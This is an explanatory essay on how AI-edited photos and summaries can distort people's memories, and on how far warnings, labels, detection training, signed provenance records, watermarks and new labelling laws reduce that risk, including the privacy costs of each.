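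An app might ask wedding guests what they remember about the bride before showing them the edited picture. But this could backfire, since early recall can make people more susceptible to later misinformation. Reflection also helps only people who have something to check the picture against. A guest who never noticed the bride's expression can study the smile for a minute and find nothing wrong. Few people will answer a question about every picture when a friend posts 40 of them.

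### Warnings tested on memory

In the Georgetown study of AI summaries, Sim and colleagues told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News, misleading summaries caused about as many memory errors in both groups, and people who trusted AI less or knew it better were no less susceptible to them.

That is too strong, because the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. If the groups were about the same size, roughly 82 people read a misleading summary that they thought came from AI, and another 82 read one that they thought came from a person. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is then about 15 percentage points. The experiment also compared two supposed authors, and the AI notice didn't warn anyone that the summary contained a mistake. Participants had no obvious reason to expect a person to describe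 a road sign more accurately. The finding is good evidence that merely attributing a text to AI gives little protection, but it is weaker evidence about explicit warnings.

Explicit warnings have worked better, even when they come after the misinformation. A 2014 meta-analysis by Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay combined the results of 25 studies in which researchers told participants, after the misleading information but before the final memory test, that some of what they had learned was wrong. On average, the warnings reduced the misinformation effect to less than half its usual size.

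The meta-analysis covers what people reported about events they had witnessed, which makes it more relevant to false memories than most research on AI warnings. It suggests that many misled people can still recover the original detail, or at least stop relying on the false one. But the researchers knew they had misled people and could warn them just before the test. A label on a photograph appears when someone looks at the picture, which may be a year before they are asked to recall the event.

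A detective could give this kind of late warning after a witness has freely described the bar fight. The detective might mention that altered pictures of the fight are circulating and ask the witness to set aside anything that might have come from one. This warning would be more specific than a small "AI" mark on a social media post, and it would come when the witness could use it.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues' study of an AI-written police report is the closest research to a label that shows the original image. In that study, body-camera footage helped protect readers' memory. The footage gave them accurate information to compare with the report, as an original picture would, but it showed them something they had not seen before.

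### Warnings tested on reasoning and belief

Other experiments have tested a wider range of warnings but measured people's conclusions instead of their memories. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), Americans read a misleading ChatGPT-generated article defending trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject, which measured how far the article had influenced their reasoning.

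The first experiment, with 603 people, tested the disclaimer that ChatGPT displayed: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Before reading the article, another group read a passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and generate falsehoods. Neither warning significantly reduced the article's influence, although the passage did lower people's general trust in AI.

The second experiment, with 620 people, used a new article with invented experts and statistics. The researchers wrote a longer passage discrediting AI and also tested debunking, or correcting misinformation after people have seen it. The debunking text told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it outlined the main criticisms of the theory. Assuming the groups were equal in size, the paper's statistical tests allow a rough estimate of how much of the article's influence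 remained.

| What people read besides the article | Influence remaining |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's disclaimer, after the article | 90% |
| Short passage discrediting AI, before the article | 89% |
| Longer passage discrediting AI, before the article | 70% |
| Debunking, after the article | 57% |
| Longer passage before and debunking after | 24% |

Each estimate could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points. Only debunking and the combination reduced the influence significantly, and debunking did not do significantly better than the longer passage. Spearing, Gile and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, because scores no longer differed significantly from those of people who had not read the misleading arguments. But the data are also compatible with a quarter of the influence remaining.

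The researchers suggest that readers who had learned to distrust AI still didn't know enough economics to see which arguments were wrong. A general notice on an edited photograph leaves its viewer in a similar position. The guest may distrust the picture without knowing that the smile is false. Naming ChatGPT or a human as the author made no significant difference in either experiment, much as in the Georgetown study.

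Deepfake videos can influence even people who know the videos are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments that measured belief in a person's guilt. In the first two, a fictional local official admitted to taking a bribe, apparently on hidden camera. In the third, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

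In the second experiment, people rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 among those who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who saw it with the specific warning. It was −0.29 in a control group that saw a version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. The warning removed about 60% of the video's influence. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed afterwards that the video was fake, but 28 of them still relied on it to judge the official guilty.

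That result may be less irrational than it sounds. The official existed only in the experiment, and participants had almost no other information about him. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, as film viewers accept that a character is a murderer. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge this framing could explain some of the influence.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,500 participants in total. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was probably false reduced judgements of guilt, but they remained higher than among people who had not seen the video. In the second experiment, some participants also learned that the supposed witness had fraud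 convictions. Together, the warning and this information removed only about half of the video's effect.

The researchers suggest that a warning leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event. If the politician didn't hit the victim, somebody else did, and participants had no other suspect. This is another reason to show viewers the original picture, because it shows what the false detail replaced.

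None of these three papers measured false memory. A person can remember a deepfake accurately, know that it is fake and still think less of the politician in it. They can also reject an edited picture today and remember its contents as real next year. The experiments show that warnings about AI often have only partial effects, but the percentages they report don't apply to memories of personal events such as a wedding.

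### Side effects of labels

If labels appear on some altered pictures but not others, people may assume that the unlabelled ones are accurate. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues cite research that calls this the implied truth effect. It could easily happen in a phone library, where someone who sees an AI notice on one picture may trust the next one more, even though the camera software merged faces in it without adding a visible notice.

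Labels can also make people doubt accurate material. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some people saw a real video of the official's confession. Without a warning, 90% relied on it to judge him guilty, compared with 66% when a warning wrongly called it a deepfake. A guilty person could benefit by calling a genuine recording fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend".

A generic reminder that deepfakes exist didn't make people significantly more likely to think the video they watched was fake, but it lowered their ratings of the official's guilt, even when the confession was real. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings. Doubt can also arise without a label. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a paper from the MIT group, report that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones.

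Warnings can have a similar drawback for memory. In 2007, Gerald Echterhoff, Stephan Groll and William Hirst found that people warned about misinformation also became less willing to report details that the later account had described correctly, an effect they called "tainted truth". A guest who distrusts every detail of an edited wedding picture could reject the smile and also the rain, which was real.

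People may stop noticing labels. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues displayed their warning on its own for at least five seconds before the video. They point out that real labels are often subtle, so the same warning might work less well on a social media feed. Their participants saw only one deepfake each, so the experiments don't show how people respond after seeing hundreds of labels. Most people would probably ignore them by then, especially if phones put the same label on a sharpened sunset photo and a picture with a person removed.

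Labelling every picture that AI has touched leaves fewer altered pictures unlabelled, but makes each label less informative. Labelling only serious changes keeps labels rare, but viewers may then take a missing label as a guarantee that a picture is unedited. A reasonable compromise is to label edits that could mislead someone about the scene, and to state what changed. Viewers would also need to know that an unlabelled picture might still have been edited. This is a judgement from partial evidence, since none of the experiments compared labelling policies over months of ordinary use.

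### Teaching people to spot fakes

In October 2026, commentators paid more attention to detection than to the design of labels. Yildirim wrote that, according to studies, the average person is about as good as a coin toss at identifying AI-generated content. Researchers are working on training, but Yildirim concluded that no foolproof solution exists yet. SmarterArticles asked who is supposed to catch an error in an AI summary, and suggested the reader, the company that sold it or "more or less nobody". Labels and training both leave much of the checking to the reader.

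Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, compared specific advice on spotting AI images with general advice and no advice. The specific tips helped people tell misleading AI images from genuine ones. The study examined people's judgements of images, not their later memories.

Brief lessons about AI's mistakes can also make people more sceptical. Tech Policy Press describes a review in which such lessons, given before people encountered misinformation, reliably made it less credible to them, by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. An average person's credibility rating would fall from the middle of the untrained group to about the 43rd percentile at the lower end of that range, and to about the 33rd at the upper end. The longer passage that Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested had an effect of 0.25 on reasoning,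 within the same range, but it was not statistically significant. A small benefit is hard to detect with about 100 people in each group, so their results and the review may disagree less than they seem to.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend media literacy programmes for the public and training in the signs of AI manipulation for judges, lawyers and police. But they suggest that understanding the technology may not protect people, because familiarity with AI filters had no significant relationship with false memories in their experiment. Understanding could still help, since their model's 95% range for the difference between the least and most familiar participants runs from about 0.8 fewer wrong answers to 1.3 more, and familiarity with filters isn't the same as training in detecting edits.

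A more basic limitation of detection is that someone who correctly concludes that a photograph was edited with AI learns no more than they would from a general label. If the software left no visible flaw around the bride's mouth, even an expert can't tell from the picture alone that she wasn't smiling.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also want education to cover how people reconstruct memories. This could be useful even when nobody can spot the edit. If people understand that a vivid detail may come from a picture, a witness has a reason to mention that picture to the police, and a family has a reason to look for the original before correcting a relative who remembers the day differently.

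## Provenance records and unaltered originals

If a family disagrees about whether the bride was smiling in a wedding picture, they can settle it if someone still has the original and the others accept that it is unedited. Whether they should accept it depends on the picture's provenance, or the file's history: which device or program made it, when, and what people have done to it since. A provenance record is information about this history attached to the file, often with a digital signature that reveals tampering.

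A provenance record is different from a label. A phone can store a detailed record without displaying any label, and anybody can type "unedited" under a fake. A record documents a picture's history, which a detector can only infer. Detectors are programs that look for traces of AI in a picture and estimate how likely it is that AI made or changed it.

A photo can mislead even when its provenance record is complete and accurate. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) notes that Apple's new system for verifying photos can't determine whether someone staged the scene. For example, an authentic, signed photo of a man with a toy gun can still mislead viewers who think the gun is real.

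### How Content Credentials work

Most signed records follow a standard called Content Credentials, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its backers include Adobe, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, according to PhoneArena. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains how Google built the standard into the Pixel 10.

When a wedding guest photographs the bride with that phone, the camera app writes a record that a camera captured the picture. The record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the picture data that changes if anyone alters the picture. The app signs the record with a secret key stored in the phone's security chip. Other software can check the signature but can't produce a new one without the key. Before certifying the key, Google checks that it comes from a genuine camera app on a genuine phone.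 The phone also adds a time stamp from a clock its owner can't reset, and can do so offline as long as it stays on.

The guest now opens the picture in Google Photos and uses AI to add a smile to the bride's face. When the guest saves the edit, the app adds it to the history and signs the updated record. Viewers who open the picture's details will find the notice "Edited with AI tools". According to a Google help page, a crop would appear as an edit with non-AI tools. If another company's app didn't record whether it used AI, the notice is "May have been edited by AI tools". None of these notices identifies which part of the picture changed.

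Next, somebody opens the file in a program that doesn't support the standard, erases another guest and leaves the old record in place. The picture no longer matches the hash in that record, so Google Photos displays an error. The error shows that the file has changed since the last signature, but not how. A harmless program could cause the same error. A newer version of the standard could too, since Google's page lists versions 2.1 and 2.2 as supported, and C2PA (2026) launched version 2.3 in February.

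Removing a record is much easier than forging one. A screenshot creates a new file without the old history, and many apps discard the history when they shrink a picture for sending. The new file produces no error because it has no record to check, so it looks like a photo from a phone that doesn't sign its pictures. More platforms are adopting the standard, including TikTok, which C2PA says joined its steering committee in July 2026. But a platform can use a record to show viewers a notice and still leave the record out of the copies they download.

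Lynch and Hanna want people to stop sorting pictures into "AI" and "not AI", because viewers wrongly assume that anything without an AI label is genuine. They prefer to sort media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made. This is more accurate, but nearly every existing family photo lacks such proof. If people start to treat media without proof as suspect, they will doubt many genuine pictures.

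A signature is also only as reliable as the camera that produces it. In September 2025, a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III would sign a picture from another source if the user combined it with a new shot in multiple-exposure mode. Nikon revoked its certificates, so honest photographers' pictures lost their proof too.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to a picture's pixels that software can detect but people can't see. Google introduced its version, SynthID, in 2023, and other companies, including OpenAI, are adopting it, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google had put SynthID in more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026.

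C2PA's Content Credentials record is stored alongside the picture data, where an app can easily drop it. TechSpot describes C2PA as watermarking genuine photos, but a watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot or moderate compression. A watermark also holds far less information. It can show that a particular company's AI made or changed a picture, but it doesn't preserve the list of edits, and heavy processing can damage it. A missing watermark proves little, because many AI tools don't add one.

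The watermark in the sharpened frame of Alex Pretti showed that somebody had used Google's AI, but fact-checkers needed the bystanders' videos to determine what Pretti was holding.

### What phones sign and record

| Phone | Ordinary photos | AI edits in the maker's own photo app |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Signs every JPEG | Signed record |
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Signed reference image, but only in a special mode | Unsigned metadata, with SynthID promised for later in 2026 |
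| Other iPhones with Apple's AI editing tools | No reference image | Same as above |
| Recent Samsung Galaxy phones | Not signed as of February 2025 | Signed record and, for some tools, a visible watermark |

Google Photos also adds a provenance record when someone uses its AI tools on a picture that never had one. That record starts with the edit, so it contains no evidence of where the picture came from. Google was bringing signed video to the Pixel 8 and later models in May 2026, according to 9to5Google.

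Samsung's approach leaves ordinary photos unverified. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) objected that the standard was originally meant to prove where genuine photos came from. A record on AI edits alone can still help a guest judge whether the friend's posted picture is faithful, if the record survives posting. It can't help a witness prove that a photo is unaltered, because a fake whose record has been stripped would have no record, just like an untouched photo.

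In September, Apple (2026) announced a different system, Apple Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro. In Reference mode, the main camera signs the data from its sensor. Apple's cloud service turns that data into a second picture that nobody can alter, and the Photos app displays it next to the normal one. Apple compares the second picture to a digital negative. Anyone can compare the two pictures and see that the smile is new, which they can't do with a list of edits.

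It could also reveal changes that happen before a phone first saves a photo. A merged group picture is the earliest version many owners have, so a signature on it would be valid even though the scene never occurred at any one moment. Lynch and Hanna say that the Pixel's description varies with the capture mode, and Google's records can show that a picture combines several sources, but not who blinked. Apple's reference image, by contrast, is meant to show what the sensor recorded.

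Few photos will have one, however. Apple made the feature optional and limited it to the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. It was not available in China at launch, and iPhones in the European Union couldn't capture reference images. 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came* reported, based on text in a test version of the software, that owners must first turn the feature on in the settings and then select Reference mode for the shot. Nobody can authenticate a normal photo afterwards. A photojournalist may remember to use Reference mode, but a person who sees a fight break out probably won't.

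Cult of Mac reported before the launch that Apple's system was apparently not based on C2PA. Recipients can check a shared reference image on their own Apple devices, but in a family with phones from several makers, some members may not be able to see the proof.

For edits, Apple relies on simpler metadata. In Apple's developer session *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab* (2026), an engineer said that Clean Up and Spatial Reframing add a note to the file, and a colleague said that the Photos app shows which edit the owner used. That is more specific than Google's notice. But ordinary photo metadata is easy to falsify, as Android Authority points out. In June Apple announced that every photo adjusted with Apple Intelligence would also carry a SynthID watermark. By September it had narrowed this to most edited images, depending on the edit, starting after a later software update.

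### Whether the original survives

A signature doesn't help a family much if they have lost the original photo. The usual editing tools are safer than the filter in the illustration by Pataranutaporn and colleagues because, unlike that filter, they generally let the owner recover the earlier version. Apple's Photos app keeps the original, so the owner can revert to it even months later. Google Photos lets owners undo edits made in its own editor or saves the edited picture as a copy, and Samsung's Gallery has a similar option to revert. The owner of the café photo could therefore probably still restore the man in the red jacket.

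People who receive an edited photo usually can't see the original, because a message or social media post normally contains only the edited version. iPhone owners can send the original and its edit history by choosing to include all of the photo's data, but few are likely to do this for a holiday picture. A friend who was there when the picture was taken therefore depends on the owner still having the original and being willing to share it.

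Owners can also lose an original while tidying up. When an app saves an edit as a copy, the library contains two nearly identical pictures, and an owner who is short of space may delete the less attractive one. In a synced library, that deletion reaches every device. Apple normally keeps deleted photos for 30 days and Google keeps backed-up ones for 60, but someone may not ask who was at the next table until a year later.

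Google Photos can also store smaller, compressed backups and then clear the full-size files from the phone. The man in the red jacket is still visible in a compressed picture, so it works almost as well as a reminder. But compression changes the data, so the old hash no longer matches, and the smaller file needs a new signed entry to have a valid record. An archive can therefore keep useful reminders without keeping perfect provenance. A family mostly needs the reminders, with the unedited pictures stored somewhere that the clean-up tool doesn't reach.

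### Detection tools, disclosure and training

Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend detection tools rather than signed provenance. They propose using the tools in courts' evidence systems and on social media platforms and news aggregators, where the tools would scan for manipulated pictures and alert users. In the October coverage, Yildirim also focused on whether people can spot fakes.

A detector can help with the many pictures that have no provenance record, but when most of the pictures are genuine, many of its warnings can be false. Suppose an evidence system receives 1,000 photographs, of which AI has altered 20. A detector that catches 90% of the altered photographs and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 18 altered photographs and 49 unaltered ones. Almost three quarters of its warnings will be false, and it will miss two altered photographs. These rates are invented, but the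 same problem affects any detector that screens mostly genuine material.

Phone cameras use AI to reduce noise and combine exposures, so a detector that correctly finds AI processing may be flagging an accurate photo. A court should ask whether the processing changed a detail in dispute. Comparing the photo with the original shows this directly, so a detector's warning is most useful as a reason to request the original file.

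The researchers also propose that political organisations and candidates should have to disclose any use of AI in campaign materials. They describe someone who attends a rally, later sees pictures in which AI has enlarged the crowd, and comes to remember a bigger event, which may lead them to overestimate the candidate's support. A disclosure would warn this voter, but "made with AI" could also mean that AI had only cleaned up the background, and it wouldn't reveal how many people were there. It also wouldn't cover an anonymous supporter who posts the same picture. Publishing the unedited photograph would let attendees check their memories against it.

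The researchers recommend training for judges, lawyers and police. They acknowledge that it would need regular updates, because visible signs of AI disappear as the tools improve. Training in how to obtain and preserve an original would stay useful longer, and it would have helped the police in Westbrook, who vouched for the edited drug photo while the unaltered one was still available.

### Labelling and provenance laws

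Several governments now require some of these marks.

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | AI services and online platforms | Add visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms must check for them | 1 September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI generators | Mark output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
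| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People and organisations that use AI professionally | Disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of AI generators with over a million monthly users | Embed hidden disclosures; offer visible ones and a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
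| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras and phones | Embed capture information by default, with a choice for the user | 1 January 2028, for new devices |

The EU's December date comes from amendments that negotiators agreed on in May 2026. California's later duties come from a 2025 amendment, which also delayed the original law's start from January to August 2026.

The EU law has two gaps that matter for family photos. First, its marking duty doesn't cover AI that assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the picture. Brightening a photo is clearly exempt and adding a person clearly isn't, but companies could dispute whether removing a bystander or slightly widening a smile is exempt. Second, the law's definition of deepfakes includes convincing edits of real pictures, but the duty to disclose them doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so a friend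 who posts an altered wedding photo doesn't have to mention the edit.

China's rules rely more on platforms. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must add a visible notice. If the metadata is missing but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must mark the file as suspected AI content. The rules also forbid people from maliciously removing or forging the marks.

The main weaknesses of Content Credentials are that records are easily lost and few cameras create them. California's requirements for platforms and camera makers address both problems, but they won't make records universal, because phones made before 2028 will stay in use for years.

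None of these laws requires anyone to keep the unedited picture. California makes police agencies save the first AI draft of a report, but the law on AI images doesn't require anyone to save the original photograph. A picture can comply with every marking rule and carry an accurate record of an AI edit even if the original no longer exists.

### A wedding photo

Suppose a guest remembers the bride smiling during the vows, and the only picture the guest has seen is the friend's edited one. The friend still has the original, signed by a Pixel, and in it the bride looks solemn. The original establishes what the camera recorded but not quite what happened, since it covers a fraction of a second and the bride may have smiled just afterwards. But if the edited picture was the guest's only reason for remembering a smile, the guest no longer has a reason to believe she smiled.

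The guest may still picture the smile after learning that the photo was altered. In 2012, Andrew Clark, Robert Nash and two colleagues had people copy simple actions, then later showed them doctored videos that seemed to show them performing others. Many formed false memories of those added actions. When the researchers told them which actions were fake, their belief that they had performed them weakened, but some of the memory-like experience remained. Psychologists call this a non-believed memory. The false belief about childhood chickenpox was the reverse, since it came without a memory.

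Participants in that experiment were told about the fakes but weren't shown the genuine footage. Showing it might work better. A guest who sees the solemn face several times will have a vivid, accurate picture to recall, but it will come from a photograph and won't restore the guest's own memory of the view from the third row. A year later, the guest might remember both faces and again be unsure which one was real. The guest could still check the original, which is enough for most families.

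The record helps only if someone thinks to check it, though. In Google Photos, a viewer has to open a menu, choose "About" and scroll down to find it, and it isn't available in the web version. People who feel sure of their memory have no reason to look. The record may help most when the person who made the edit sees it. The owner of the café photo who has forgotten erasing a man might see "Edited with AI tools", remember making the edit and revert the picture before answering.

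### A crime-scene photo

In the case of the fight outside a bar, if the sharpening tool left a record or watermark that survived reposting, investigators could tell that AI had changed the frame the witness saw. They would then know to question whether the dark object was a pistol. But the bystander's original video is blurred at that moment, so even a perfect signature would prove only that the blur is genuine. Investigators couldn't use the video to identify the object, as they could use the wedding original to correct the guest's memory.

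The original can still contain other useful evidence, such as a clearer frame two seconds later. Investigators would need to get the whole video from the bystander's phone, because the copies online may be shorter, compressed and lack a provenance record. They should ask quickly, before the bystander deletes the video to free up space. Apple's Reference mode wouldn't have helped, since it is for photos and the bystander would have had to select it in advance.

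Investigators should take the witness's account before they show her the original. An authentic recording is also post-event information and, like an altered one, can supply details she never noticed. For the same reason, an officer's notes are a better check on body-camera footage if the officer writes them before watching it.

A provenance record also can't undo what she already remembers, or recover what she would have remembered if she had never seen the sharpened frame. Once she learns that software drew the pistol, she may honestly withdraw the claim, keep it, or become unsure about everything else in her account. In each case the jury would be better informed, because the lawyers could explain where the pistol in the picture came from.

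### The privacy cost

The information that makes a photo trustworthy can also expose the person who took it. If a phone signed every picture with the same key, anyone could match a photo posted under the owner's name with one posted anonymously. That could endanger a witness who photographs a gang or a police officer. Lynch and Hanna say that the Pixel avoids this by using each key for only one picture, and that Google doesn't log the internet addresses that could connect a certificate to a user. The photo's time, place and contents may still identify the owner.

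Apple's system appears to involve a harder trade-off between privacy and proof. According to 9to5Mac's account of the test version, Apple doesn't receive the raw photo, only some sensor information and metadata. But if an owner shares all of a photo's data, the file may include unique hardware identifiers and any uncropped footage. Someone who cropped a child or a house number out of a picture could send the cropped part to strangers without realising. Apple can't remove the identifiers without weakening the proof, because they let it revoke earlier authentications if it finds that a sensor has been compromised.

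Keeping originals also has a drawback, because people often edit pictures to protect someone. A bystander may be relieved that the photographer erased them, and a woman who has left a violent partner may want every picture of her new street deleted. A rule that forced phones to keep originals for ever would take that choice away from both of them.

For ordinary photos, the best compromise is probably to keep the original by default in the owner's private library, mark the shared copy as edited, and let the owner delete the original after a clear warning. People should be able to share a picture without its signed capture data, and courts and newspapers should not treat a missing signature as a sign of dishonesty. Under these rules, a dishonest owner could delete an inconvenient original, and an anonymous witness's photo would be harder to verify. But most disputes over family pictures can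 be settled without a signature, and in a criminal case, investigators can ask the witness for the signed file without requiring everyone else to publish theirs.
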